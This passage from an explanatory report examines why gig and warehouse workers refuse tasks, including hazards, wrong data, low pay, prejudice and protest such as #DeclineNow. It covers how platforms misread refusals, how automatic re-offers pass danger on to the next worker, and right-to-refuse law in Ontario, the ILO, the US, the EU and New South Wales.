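| Cause | Example | What it implies about the allocation system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Ice covers the customer's steps | The system is sending people into danger, probably because it has no data on the ice |
| Wrong data | A parcel listed at 8 kg weighs 28 kg | Every task that relies on the same record will be wrong too |
| Mismatch | A courier on a bicycle gets six crates of water | The task may suit someone else, but the system ignores a limit of this worker or vehicle |
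| Low pay | A six-mile delivery pays $4 | The price is too low, though the task may be safe |
| Preference | A picker wants to stay near a friend | Usually nothing |
| Prejudice | A driver cancels after seeing the passenger's name | The task is fine, and software that learns from the refusal will treat the passenger worse |
| Collective protest | Couriers decline every order on a Friday evening | The dispute is about pay or conditions, and most of the refused orders are ordinary ones |

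Wrong data is easy to overlook because workers usually report the problem it causes rather than the error itself. Someone who finds that a parcel weighs 28 kg will say it is too heavy. If the operator sends two people, the lift is safe, but the listed weight is still wrong and the next depot will have the same problem. So when a worker objects to a weight, an address or an entrance, someone should compare the objection with the record the instruction was based on.

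A mismatch between worker and task can look like a preference. A short picker may have to climb the racking to reach a shelf that a tall colleague can reach from the floor. When the colleague does the task without complaint, the first picker's refusal can look choosy in the log. If she repeatedly refuses top shelves but accepts everything else, her height is a more likely explanation than laziness.

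Even a preference can reveal an error. If couriers dislike a restaurant because its staff keep them waiting for 20 minutes, the software's estimate of the job's length is probably too low. Workers may also protest about safety, for instance after a colleague's death, so refusals classed as protest should still be investigated.

### When low pay and danger go together

A single refusal can have several causes. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models courier pay by assuming that a low-paying delivery covers about six miles and costs the courier 60 cents a mile in fuel and maintenance. A $4 order then leaves the courier 40 cents.

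Suppose a $4 order would leave a courier $0.40 before counting the risk of injury. The customer's steps are icy, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall that would cost the courier $1,000 in lost earnings. The average loss from falls is $1 per delivery, so the courier is better off declining. If the order paid $7, it would leave $3.40 before counting the risk, and a courier who needed the money might well climb the steps. A courier who declines the $4 order can therefore honestly select "pay too low" even though the steps are dangerous.

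An app that accepts only one reason forces this courier to leave something out. It could let workers choose several reasons, or ask what would have to change before they would take the job. An answer like "salt on the steps" would give the operator something to fix, while "three dollars more" would be less helpful because the steps would still be icy. The operator should therefore investigate any hazard a worker mentions, even if the worker also complains about the pay.

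### How much a second refusal adds

When workers give no reason, the operator can look at whether others refuse the same task. In the earlier example without a penalty, 2% of tasks were dangerous, and workers refused 60% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. A refusal was therefore 12 times as likely for a dangerous task. The chance that a refused task is dangerous follows from Bayes' rule:

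odds after the refusal = odds before × P(refused | dangerous) / P(refused | safe)

The odds before any refusal are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. One refusal multiplies them by 12, which gives 0.245. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the result is 0.245 / 1.245, or the 20% precision found earlier.

If a second worker independently refuses, the probability that the task is dangerous rises to about 75% (odds of 2.94). If the second worker accepts instead, the probability falls to about 9%, because workers accept 40% of dangerous tasks and 95% of safe ones. That is still more than four times the original 2%, so one acceptance doesn't prove that the first worker was wrong.

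"Independently" is a strong condition. It means one worker's refusal doesn't make another's more likely, either among safe tasks or among dangerous ones. A cause the workers share breaks this condition, and low pay is probably the most common such cause.

Suppose that one task in ten pays badly, whether or not it is dangerous. Workers refuse 41% of the safe tasks that pay badly and 1% of the safe tasks that pay well, so they still refuse 5% of safe tasks overall. They refuse 60% of dangerous tasks whatever the pay. Out of 1,000 tasks, two workers in a row would refuse about 7 dangerous ones and 17 safe ones. If their refusals of safe tasks were independent, they would both refuse only two or three safe ones.

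| Chance that the task is dangerous | After one refusal | After two refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals are independent | 20% | 75% |
| Low pay is a shared cause, and the operator ignores pay | 20% | 30% |
| Tasks that pay badly | 3% | 4% |
| Tasks that pay well | 55% | 99% |

The second refusal adds much less evidence of danger than before, since it mostly confirms that the task pays badly. An operator who takes pay into account can judge danger far better, because in this example one refusal of a well-paid task is much stronger evidence of danger than two refusals of a badly paid one.

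For the two dangerous tasks that also pay badly, low pay explains the refusals so well that the calculation nearly rules out danger. Counting more refusals doesn't fix this, so for badly paid tasks the operator depends on workers' stated reasons or on an inspection. Real pay may also vary with danger, for example when a platform adds a bonus in bad weather, and that would change the figures for well-paid tasks.

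Workers can also share information. If a courier declines an address because of a loose dog and warns a chat group, and ten others then decline it too, the log contains 11 refusals based on one sighting. The system should treat them as little more evidence than a single refusal, although the warning may well be correct.

### The #DeclineNow campaign

The clearest example of refusals with a shared cause is #DeclineNow, a campaign that two DoorDash drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started in 2019. They believed that when a driver declined an order, DoorDash offered it to someone else for perhaps 25 cents more. So they used Facebook groups to ask other drivers to decline every order below $7.

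A driver who declines alone gains nothing directly from the higher price, because the next driver gets it. Declining pays only if enough others do the same. Sigg and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when it does. In their model, an order starts at $4 and goes to a random courier who is free. Couriers outside the campaign accept any price. Those in the campaign decline until the price reaches $7, which takes 12 refusals at 25 cents each. If q is the share of free couriers who belong to the campaign, then

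P(a campaign member delivers the order) = q¹³

because 12 members have to decline it and a 13th has to accept. (The software may pick the same person more than once.) With q at one half, this happens about once in 8,000 orders. With q at nine in ten, it happens about once in four.

The number of couriers matters as much as the number who join the campaign. The model has 60 orders an hour, each taking 30 minutes, so 30 couriers can just keep up. With 30 or fewer, a free courier has no competition and can hold out for $7. Members make two deliveries an hour for $3 more each, so they earn $6 an hour more than non-members. With more than 30, non-members can take an order at $4.50 or $5 after members have pushed up the price. The average courier still earns more than without the campaign, but members can earn less than non-members.

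Some evidence suggests that the strategy works outside the model. Sigg and colleagues cite a test by drivers in a Facebook group, in which those who accepted every offer made $12.41 an hour before expenses and those who declined low offers made $21.15. The drivers were not neutral, and differences in hours or neighbourhoods could account for part of the gap. A campaigner also reported that the pay for a Deliveroo job rose from £6.04 to £9.20 after riders refused it for 90 minutes.

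A hazard detector that assumed refusals were independent would do very badly during such a campaign. If half of the free couriers took part, a quarter of safe $4 orders would collect at least two refusals, and the detector would rate each of those orders at least 75% likely to be dangerous. If nine in ten took part, more than a quarter of the safe orders would collect 12 refusals. When couriers are scarce, one person in the model produces all 12 by declining the same order until the price reaches $7. An operator should therefore count how many different people refused a task.

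The campaign's refusals would also be recognisable, because its members stop refusing at $7. If couriers decline orders below that price from every building and accept those above it, pay is the obvious explanation. But if they also decline $9 orders from one building, someone should visit it. This comparison is impossible when every order from a building pays less than $7, as may happen with a cheap takeaway that has a dangerous back entrance.

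In the model, the platform never changes its rule for raising prices, and the food never gets cold, however often couriers decline deliveries. Actual platforms do respond to campaigns of this kind.

### How platform managers interpret refusals

Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed the people who decide on those responses. Between July 2023 and April 2024 they held 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for a total of 10 food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers' jobs ranged from data science to public affairs, and five had left their companies by the time they were interviewed.

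The managers mostly noticed unusual behaviour in data, such as a change in how often couriers rejected orders or a payment nobody could explain. There were so many transactions that they often found problems by luck, and one manager said it was hard to see an issue within a week or two. That delay may be short enough to catch someone who is inflating fees, but if couriers were rejecting orders because of ice, the ice would probably have melted before a manager noticed.

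To work out what the pattern meant, managers usually checked first whether their own software was set up badly, then classed what couriers had done as gaming, fraud or protest. Gaming included rejecting an order repeatedly to raise the fee. Fraud included marking food as delivered and keeping it. Protest meant withdrawing labour together, and managers generally assumed that the couriers who did this wanted more money.

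A courier who rejects an order because an underpass has flooded is responding to danger, not to pay, preference, prejudice or protest. In the data, however, 20 such rejections could look like 20 attempts to raise the fee. If the couriers logged off instead, managers might think they had left for a rival company. One manager said that when riders leave without notice, the platform could assume that a competitor is paying more and "everybody went there".

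Some managers did check whether a rider had really been at a restaurant. One team compared the phone's connection with the rider's supposed location, and another manager would ask the restaurant. One manager said "potentially fraudulent" rather than "fraud". These companies evidently have people who can investigate a strange pattern, and asking a few couriers why they rejected an order would take less work than analysing phone signals.

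The platforms made different changes depending on which explanation they accepted. To deter gaming, one capped the fee at £45 and set a time limit, so that after 15 minutes of rejections it tells the customer that no riders are available. If riders refused because an underpass was flooded, neither the customer nor anyone else reading that message will find out. To reduce false delivery reports, the same platform introduced a two-digit code that the customer gives the courier, which cut such reports from about 2% to about 0.2%. The code is well targeted because it doesn't affect anyone's decision to refuse.

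Other responses were blunter. One manager described a notice, followed by a warning, a temporary block and then a permanent block. At another company, software blocked couriers for a couple of hours as soon as it detected a suspicious pattern. During strikes, some platforms automatically reduce the number of restaurants customers can order from, which protects service for the remaining customers. If a platform responded to a flood in the same way, it would also reduce the number of couriers on the road, but nobody at the platform would learn about the flood.

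Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers who exploit a gap in the system often end up helping the platform close it, and that the new rule then applies to everyone. A courier who has never tried to raise a fee faces the same cap and checks as one who has.

Because the interviews were about resistance in general, they can't show how often a platform has misread a safety refusal, or whether any of the 10 has done so. The managers are also unlikely to be typical, since most of those the researchers contacted did not give an interview. The study does establish that several platforms had ready-made categories for dishonest and organised refusals. An operator who wants to find hazards needs to add "the instruction may be wrong" to those categories, and to assign someone to check that possibility before any penalty applies.

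### Refusals based on who the customer is

Some workers refuse a job because of the customer rather than the task. For *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2016) had people request rides in Seattle and Boston. In sparsely populated areas, drivers were more than three times as likely to cancel on a man who used an African American-sounding name as on one who used a white-sounding name. Across the study, black passengers had about twice as many cancellations, according to Quartz's *Uber drivers are twice as likely to cancel on black riders*.

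The effect of passengers' names on cancellations depended on when drivers saw them. *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2021), which covers nearly 1,000 rides in Boston, found that names had no effect on cancellations at Lyft, Uber's main US competitor. The researchers had expected this because Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting, so a prejudiced driver could decline the request instead of accepting it and then cancelling. The passenger would never know, but Lyft could find out by comparing declined requests across passengers.

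The 2021 version also found that the extra cancellations did not measurably lengthen waits on Uber, probably because another driver was usually nearby. A company that monitored only waiting times could therefore miss the discrimination. Software trained on the cancellations would still learn from it, and might treat certain passengers, or the places where they live, as hard to serve.

Hiding names until pick-up would remove the most obvious cue. Ge and colleagues caution that it could also create other ways of treating passengers unequally. For example, a driver who can't see a name may decide based on the address, and the refusals would then affect everyone in the neighbourhood.

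Disabled passengers report similar treatment. In September 2025 the US government sued Uber for disability discrimination, alleging that its drivers routinely refused to carry blind people with service animals and people with folding wheelchairs. The U.S. Department of Justice says it is seeking $125 million for people who had complained. Uber disputes the allegations. In March 2026 the court denied Uber's motion to dismiss, which lets the case proceed but does not establish that the allegations are true. The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* mentions an earlier nationwide settlement between Uber and blind passengers over service animals.

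CBS News' *Uber denies rides to passengers with disabilities, Justice Department claims in lawsuit* reports the government's allegation that Uber charged cancellation fees to passengers whom drivers had unlawfully turned away. If so, some of Uber's records may list drivers' refusals as passengers' cancellations. An engineer who searched only for drivers' refusals would then miss these cases, and software that scores customers could count the refusals against the passengers.

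### How a whole district can lose its service

Suppose two districts are equally safe and each gets 1,000 delivery offers. In the first, couriers refuse 5% of the offers, or 50. In the second, a fifth of the couriers refuse every offer because they dislike the people who live there, and the rest refuse 5%, which makes 240 refusals in total. The check for unusual refusal rates described earlier would raise an alarm at 71 refusals, so it would flag the second district.

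If the software treats those 240 refusals as evidence of danger, it may quote longer delivery times there or offer fewer deliveries. Customers then order less, so fewer couriers wait nearby, and the remaining orders require a longer trip to the restaurant. Even couriers without any prejudice now have a financial reason to refuse. If the operator finally closes the district, thousands of residents lose the service. The selective labels problem also recurs, because nobody makes the deliveries that could have shown the district was safe.

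Looking at who refused would help show whether the streets are dangerous. In this example, a fifth of the couriers made 200 of the 240 refusals, while the others deliver in the same streets without trouble. That could happen if the streets are safe, but also if a few couriers had been robbed there and the others hadn't. The only way to tell is to ask those who refused what happened. An operator can check a report of a robbery at a particular corner or a broken step at number 14, but not a report that just says "bad area".

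A dispute in Washington, D.C., shows how hard it can be to separate danger from exclusion. In mid-2022 Amazon stopped using its own delivery system in two low-income ZIP codes, 20019 and 20020, and relied on outside carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit*. Both ZIP codes are mostly Black. Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024) reports that the share of Prime packages arriving there within two days fell from over 72% in 2021 to about 25% in 2023, against 74% for the District as a whole.

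Amazon says it made the change solely to protect drivers, after targeted acts against people delivering its packages there. By that account, the change was a deliberate safety decision rather than something software learned from refusals. But software that did learn from refusals could reach the same result without anyone deciding on it.

If drivers were attacked, Amazon had good reason to act. Its response may not have needed to cover two entire ZIP codes, since many streets there may have had no incidents. The other carriers kept delivering there, but people who target Amazon's vans may leave postal workers alone. A map of the attacks by street and hour would resolve much of this uncertainty.

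The lawsuit also concerns secrecy. According to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, when customers complained about slow deliveries, Amazon's staff told them the delays were "never on purpose". Amazon says it always tells customers at checkout when to expect their orders. Residents can't dispute a claim that their street is dangerous if they don't know anyone has made it, so an operator who limits service because of a hazard should tell them why.

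### The Bologna ruling on ignored reasons

An operator may discriminate against some workers if it skips this sorting and treats every refusal alike, whatever the reason. Deliveroo did something similar in Italy with riders who missed booked shifts, and on 31 December 2020 a labour court in Bologna ruled that the practice was discriminatory.

In the system that Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021) describes, riders booked sessions each Monday for the following week. The 15% with the best scores could book from 11 am, the next 25% from 3 pm and everyone else from 5 pm, when few sessions were left. A rider who testified for the unions had been in all three groups and estimated that the first could book up to 40 hours, the second 13 to 17, and the third one or two.

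The score had two parts, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and didn't log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation measured how often a rider was available from 8 to 10 pm on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Riders who were logged in could freely refuse individual orders, so the case was about missed sessions rather than refused orders.

Three local unions argued that the score punished riders for striking. Deliveroo replied that booking was optional and that a rider who was ill or on strike could log in and deliver nothing. The judge rejected this because the app let riders log in only from inside the zone they had booked, so a rider who was ill or on strike would still have had to go there.

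Deliveroo said it neither knew nor wanted to know why a rider had missed a session. The judge held that it discriminated by treating all absences alike, since a rider who stayed away for a trivial reason lost as much as one who was on strike, ill or caring for a sick child. Under Italian law this was indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision. Deliveroo had already dropped the system in November 2020.

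The decision rests on anti-discrimination law and mainly concerns the right to strike. It doesn't cover every reason a worker might have for refusing work, and the judge did not consider a rider who stays at home because the roads are icy. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) quotes a separate Italian rule that bans platforms from giving a rider less work for not accepting a job, but the court did not need that rule to decide this case.

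Deliveroo's own witness said that company procedures allowed staff to consider the reason for an absence in only two situations: when the company's website had crashed, and when an accident had demonstrably kept the rider from working consecutive shifts. In both, staff could use a special program to restore the rider's score. A rider who stayed home because the roads were icy would therefore lose points, even though one who went out and broke a wrist could keep a good score. The judge concluded from the two exceptions that Deliveroo could have taken other reasons into account and had chosen not to.

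## What to do with a refused task, and what the law requires

Sorting a refusal by cause takes longer than an app takes to offer the job to someone else. A courier who turns back at an icy staircase may still be typing the reason when the app offers the next courier the same delivery. If the second courier accepts, that courier faces the same risk of falling.

### How a re-offer passes the danger on

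Delivery apps have good reason to re-offer refused orders automatically, because most are harmless and the food is getting cold. For a dangerous task, however, a re-offer undoes the refusal. In the earlier example without a penalty, workers refused 12 of 20 dangerous tasks and carried out 8, on the assumption that a refused task went no further. If the software keeps offering each refused task to other workers, who decide independently, the share of dangerous tasks that nobody has accepted after k offers is

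0.6ᵏ

After five offers, about 8% of the 20 dangerous tasks remain unaccepted, so workers have accepted more than 18 of them. Twelve people correctly refused at the first offer, but their refusals prevented fewer than two of the tasks.

Re-offered tasks also tend to end up with workers who need the money. Suppose half of the workers are short of money and refuse 30% of dangerous tasks, while the other half refuse 90%, so the average is still 60%. The first group accepts 70% of the dangerous tasks it is offered and the second group 10%, so seven in every eight acceptances come from the first. If refused tasks are not re-offered, workers who are short of money do 7 of the 20 dangerous tasks. If the software re-offers every task until someone accepts, they do 17 or 18.

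Raising the fee strengthens this effect, as in the earlier example of the icy steps. Unless the courier who finally accepts gets hurt, the log ends with a completed delivery, and an engineer reading it later will probably conclude that the job was underpaid.

Holding every refused task would be wasteful, though. In the same example, workers refuse 61 of 1,000 tasks, and 49 of the 61 are safe. The operator therefore needs a short automatic pause for any refusal that might concern safety, and a rule for deciding which pauses to extend.

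### The first ten minutes

Within seconds, the worker should get a message confirming that the refusal was received, that they no longer have to do the task, and that the refusal won't count against them while someone looks into it. Without this message, the worker may go back and try the task again. The software can send it automatically, and shouldn't ask for a photo of the hazard before doing so.

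Next, someone has to find out whether the worker is safe now. It is usually better to ask the worker to stop at the nearest place that looks safe than to return to the station. The driver in Illinois could have driven towards the tornado by going back. Someone with a weather map or a building plan can then advise the worker from where they stopped. A worker who is hurt or under threat should get the emergency number before being asked any questions.

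The software should stop offering a task as soon as a worker refuses it, before anyone has judged the refusal, because an operator can lift an unnecessary hold a minute later but can't undo a fall. The hold often has to cover more than one task, so the software has to find others that involve the same place, equipment or load and warn the people doing them. If a steel plate at a loading bay is loose, for example, it's unsafe to move any pallet across it, and two workers may already be on their way there.

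Then the report has to reach someone on duty who can cancel the task, close the bay or accept a late delivery without asking anyone. The dispatcher in Illinois said they couldn't call drivers back unless Amazon told them to, so the driver spent the critical minutes arguing with someone who had no power to agree. If the first person doesn't answer within two minutes, the software should try a second. If nobody answers, a task with a serious reported hazard should stay on hold, because otherwise its release would depend on how busy the supervisor was.

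A platform can afford to staff this if its system separates safety refusals from the rest. If couriers refuse 1% of a city's 20,000 daily orders for safety reasons, and each report takes five minutes, the work takes about 17 hours a day, or roughly two people on eight-hour shifts. A language model can read the messages and put the urgent ones first, but it can't see the conditions they describe.

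Only after these steps should the operator decide what happens to the task.

| What the person on duty finds | What to do with the task | What the next worker needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hazard is still there | Cancel or postpone it | Nobody gets the task |
| Someone can remove or avoid the hazard | Change the entrance, the equipment or the number of people | The original hazard and what has changed |
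| The task didn't suit the first worker or vehicle | Re-offer it to someone it suits | The weight, the stairs or whatever else made it unsuitable |
| Someone checked and found nothing | Re-offer it at the normal fee | What the first worker reported, and when someone checked |
| Nobody can check | Keep it on hold if the hazard could be serious; otherwise re-offer it | The report, and the fact that nobody has checked it |
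| The only objection was the pay | Re-offer it, at a higher fee if necessary | The usual details of the job |

The fee should not change while a reported hazard remains unchecked. An operator who cancels the order should tell the customer the real reason, because the customer may be the only person who can fix the hazard, for example by salting icy steps.

### How long to hold a task

A hold costs working time, and releasing the task risks an injury. Holding it until someone has checked is worthwhile if

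D < p × q × L

where D is the working time lost to the delay, p is the probability that the hazard is real, q is the probability that it injures the next worker if it is real, and L is the working time that an injury costs. The formula assumes that the check will find the hazard if there is one.

For example, a picker refuses to lift a parcel that the software lists at 8 kg. Suppose that if the parcel is much heavier, lifting it alone has a 1 in 200 chance of straining the picker's back, and that a strain leads to 200 lost hours of work. Then q × L is one hour, and the longest delay worth accepting is p times 60 minutes.

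If the picker only pressed the refusal button, p might be 20%, the precision in the earlier example. The operator should then accept a delay of up to 12 minutes. If the picker also said "feels like 30 kilos", p might be 80%, and the limit rises to 48 minutes. Fetching a scale takes five minutes, so the supervisor should hold the parcel in either case. If weighing it meant missing a truck and adding half an hour's work, only the specific complaint would justify the wait.

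The supervisor can also avoid the wait by treating the parcel as heavy until someone weighs it, and sending two people to lift it. This is often quicker than first settling whether the worker was right.

The formula doesn't work when the hazard could kill, because a death can't sensibly be measured in working hours and nobody can estimate a probability of 1 in 50,000 from a text message. If a worker reports a live cable, floodwater or a person with a weapon, the operator should hold the task, however long the delay, until someone has confirmed that the danger is gone. Some workers will make such reports dishonestly, but for most deliveries, believing a false report only means that a meal arrives cold.

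If a delay would endanger someone else, for example because the courier is carrying insulin, the dispatcher has to find a safer way to deliver the order, perhaps by another road or through the emergency services. Quietly re-offering it to the next courier would still be wrong.

### What Ontario requires employers to tell the next worker

Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act sets out a procedure close to these steps. A worker may refuse work if they have reason to believe that a machine, the physical condition of the workplace or violence is likely to endanger them. They must report the refusal promptly, and the supervisor must investigate at once with the worker and, if there is one, a workers' representative present. Meanwhile, the worker stays in a safe place nearby.

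If the worker still has reasonable grounds to refuse after that, the employer or the worker calls an inspector. While they wait, the employer may give the worker other reasonable work and must keep paying them. The employer may also assign the refused work to somebody else, but only after telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it, with a workers' representative present. The second worker has the same right to refuse.

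This duty to tell the next worker applies while the inspector's decision is pending. An app would have re-offered the task long before then, so to give the same protection, an operator has to apply the rule from the first refusal. A representative can't realistically be present for every food order, but the app can show a notice above the accept button, such as "A courier turned back here at 18:40 because of ice on the outside steps. Nobody has checked since."

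The notice should describe the hazard and leave out the first worker's name and any impressions that nobody can check, such as "rough area". Someone has to follow up a report like "the man at number 14 threatened me with a knife" before anyone else goes to that address.

A second courier who declines after reading the notice adds little evidence, as does one who declines after a warning in a chat group. Reports from couriers who accept the job are far more useful, so the app should ask everyone who goes to a flagged address what they found, and remove the notice when it is out of date.

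Telling workers about a hazard doesn't make it safe, and a platform could misuse the notice to shift responsibility onto whoever accepts the job. The workers who most need the money would take it knowing the risk. A warning is reasonable for a slippery path that a careful person can manage, but it can't replace putting the job on hold when a porch is collapsing.

### The new international right to leave danger

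The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. In June 2026 it adopted Convention 193, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. Article 5 requires states to ensure that platform workers can stop work and leave "without suffering undue consequences" if they have "reasonable justification" for thinking that their life or health is in imminent and serious danger. Workers who do so must inform the platform without delay.

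The legal test is whether the worker reasonably believed the danger was "imminent and serious". A courier who turns back at a bridge that later proves sound may still have had the right to refuse, even though an analyst comparing outcomes would count the refusal as a mistake. The words "imminent and serious" exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as a back injury from months of carrying heavy parcels.

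The Convention doesn't define "undue consequences". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads the phrase as ruling out penalties that automated systems impose, for example on a rider who stops during severe weather or a driver who disconnects when exhausted. On that reading, a platform probably couldn't let such a refusal lower a worker's acceptance rate if the rate affects later offers. De Stefano, a labour law professor, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. Platforms may argue for a narrower reading, for instance that an unpaid wait for the next order is a normal part of the job and not an undue consequence.

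Article 5 covers the refusal and the report, but it does not require the platform to hold the task or warn the next worker. ILO Convention 155 of 1981, an older treaty mainly about employees, goes a little further and bars employers from requiring workers to return while an imminent and serious danger continues.

Other articles of Convention 193 could fill part of this gap. Article 4 requires states to take measures to prevent accidents in platform work, and a government could use it to require holds. Article 6 requires protection from violence and harassment, including by customers. De Stefano gives the example of a cleaner who reports being threatened in a client's home, and argues that the platform should stop assigning that cleaner there.

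If an automated decision leads to an account being suspended or deactivated, Article 15 entitles the worker to request a review "as appropriate", with appropriate human involvement. It also entitles them to a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their access to work. A courier who suspects they are getting fewer orders because they turned back at a flood could ask for an explanation, although the platform might argue that a drop in offers is not a significant decision.

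None of this binds any country yet. The Convention comes into force twelve months after the ILO has registered two ratifications, so it can't apply before mid-2027. After that it will bind only the states that ratify it, and they may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if "special problems of a substantial nature" arise. Unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify in September 2026, according to *Mauritius*, a report from BWI, a global federation of construction unions.

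The delegates adopted the text by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. RIPESS (2026), an international network of social economy organisations, reports that only two governments voted against it, the United States and New Zealand. Germany, the United Kingdom and India were among the 11 governments that abstained. Couriers in several large markets may therefore wait a long time for this right.

### The narrow American rule

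In the United States, a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, protects some employees who refuse dangerous work. All of the following conditions have to hold:

- The employee refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
- The danger is too urgent to wait for the normal enforcement process, such as an inspection.
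- Where possible, the employee has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer hasn't done so.

The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At a Whirlpool plant in Ohio, maintenance workers had to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor to collect parts that had fallen from a conveyor. In June 1974 one of them fell through it and died. Less than two weeks later, two others refused to go onto the screen. The foreman sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files.

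The Court stressed that the regulation doesn't require the employer to pay workers for the time they aren't working, and doesn't let them order the employer to fix the hazard or keep other people away from it. They also risk dismissal if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably. Under the regulation, Whirlpool's workers could refuse to step onto the screen, but they couldn't stop the foreman from sending somebody else.

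Many refusals that would be useful to an operator fall outside these conditions, so an operator who treats only legally protected refusals as safety reports will miss most of the information. A picker who refuses a 28 kg parcel labelled 8 kg probably doesn't face death or serious injury in the sense of the regulation. A worker who refuses to use a forklift with weak brakes might, but would first have to ask for a repair if possible. A system that logs the time and wording of each refusal could help that worker prove that they asked. An employee who believes the employer has retaliated has 30 days to complain to the federal safety agency.

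### The EU's rules

For employees in the European Union, the closest thing to a duty to hold a refused task is in the 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work (89/391/EEC). The directive protects workers who leave a dangerous area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Except in special, justified cases, it also bars employers from asking workers to resume work while a serious and imminent danger remains. Offering the task to another employee would arguably break this rule if the first one had reported such a danger and nobody had dealt with it.

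The Platform Work Directive of 2024 adds rules for the software. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. An operator has to check the national rules, because a courier generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, even if the government has missed the deadline.

The directive requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that affect their work, including how they allocate tasks. Platforms must evaluate the effects of the systems' decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Platforms also need enough staff with the training and authority to override automated decisions. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. A worker who challenges a decision to restrict their account should get a reasoned reply within two weeks.

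The directive also requires platforms to assess the risk of accidents that their automated systems create, take preventive measures, and avoid using the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. It seems obvious that this assessment should cover any rule that automatically re-offers an order after a courier reports ice. But the directive sets no time limit for responding to a hazard report, and a review that takes two weeks is too slow to protect the next courier who is offered the order.

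### The law on digital work systems in New South Wales

New South Wales is the first Australian state to specifically regulate the safety risks of digital work systems, according to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons. The new law defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Under section 21A, as printed in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), any business that allocates work through such a system must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation doesn't put a worker's health and safety at risk.

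The business must also consider whether the allocation leads to excessive workloads, excessive performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. The general duty is broad enough to include ice and loose steel plates, although they aren't on that list. Re-offering a refused task is itself an allocation of work. Under the state's existing safety act, what is reasonably practicable depends partly on what the business knows or ought to know about the hazard. Once a courier has reported ice, the company can hardly argue that it couldn't have known. Blaming a supplier's software wouldn't help either, because the business remains responsible even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work, according to Holding Redlich, another law firm.

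The law also lets union officials with a safety permit require reasonable help from a company to inspect its digital work system if they suspect a breach. They must give at least 48 hours' notice, and a company that refuses to help can be fined up to A$66,770. An official may therefore ask an operator what its software did after a worker refused a task. Business groups object that officials could access emails and payroll files. Mallesons reports that the state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election.

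Most of the law had not started by mid-2026. It received assent on 18 February, but only the provisions needed to prepare guidelines on inspections took effect, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. SafeWork NSW says on its page *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* that the rest will start at least one month after the guidelines are published. The law firm Holding Redlich disagrees, saying the safety duties don't have to wait for the guidelines. Either way, the government has to set a start date for those duties.

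Workers in the state already have a right to stop work over a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. They must notify the business as soon as they can and stay available for other suitable work.

### Who is left out

The American regulation applies only to employees, so it doesn't protect couriers or drivers who really are independent contractors. Most delivery and ride-hailing platforms in the US classify their workers as contractors. The EU's 1989 directive also leaves out the self-employed.

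The Platform Work Directive's rules on explanations and on human decisions about accounts apply to everyone who works through a platform, but its safety rules apply only to those in an employment relationship. To narrow this gap, the directive includes a presumption that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls and directs them. A courier who doesn't meet that test can ask why the platform closed their account, but can't invoke the duty to assess accident risks.

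| Rule | Self-employed workers | The next worker | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ILO Convention 193, Article 5 | Included, on platforms | No specific duty | Not in force |
| US regulation on refusals | Left out | No specific duty | In force |
| Ontario's safety act | Contractors included on its wording | Must hear about the refusal and the reasons while an inspector's decision is pending | In force |
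| EU framework directive | Left out | Employer must not ask workers to resume during serious and imminent danger | In force through national laws |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Included for explanations and reviews, left out of the safety rules | No specific duty | National deadline 2 December 2026 |
| New South Wales, section 21A | Contractors can count as workers | Any re-offer would fall under the general duty | Awaiting a start date in mid-2026 |

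Convention 193 has the opposite gap, since it includes the self-employed but applies only to digital labour platforms. An ordinary warehouse falls outside it even if software assigns every task there. A 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries, cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, found that 90% of the US managers worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% for the European countries. Warehouse employees can usually rely on general safety law instead, but that doesn't necessarily give them an explanation of what the software decided.

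For an operator in several countries, giving everyone the same right to refuse and the same hold is simpler than keeping a separate procedure for each legal status. With separate procedures, someone would have to work out a courier's status while the courier stands in floodwater, even though the danger is the same for employees and the self-employed.

### Why workers with authority to stop work seldom use it

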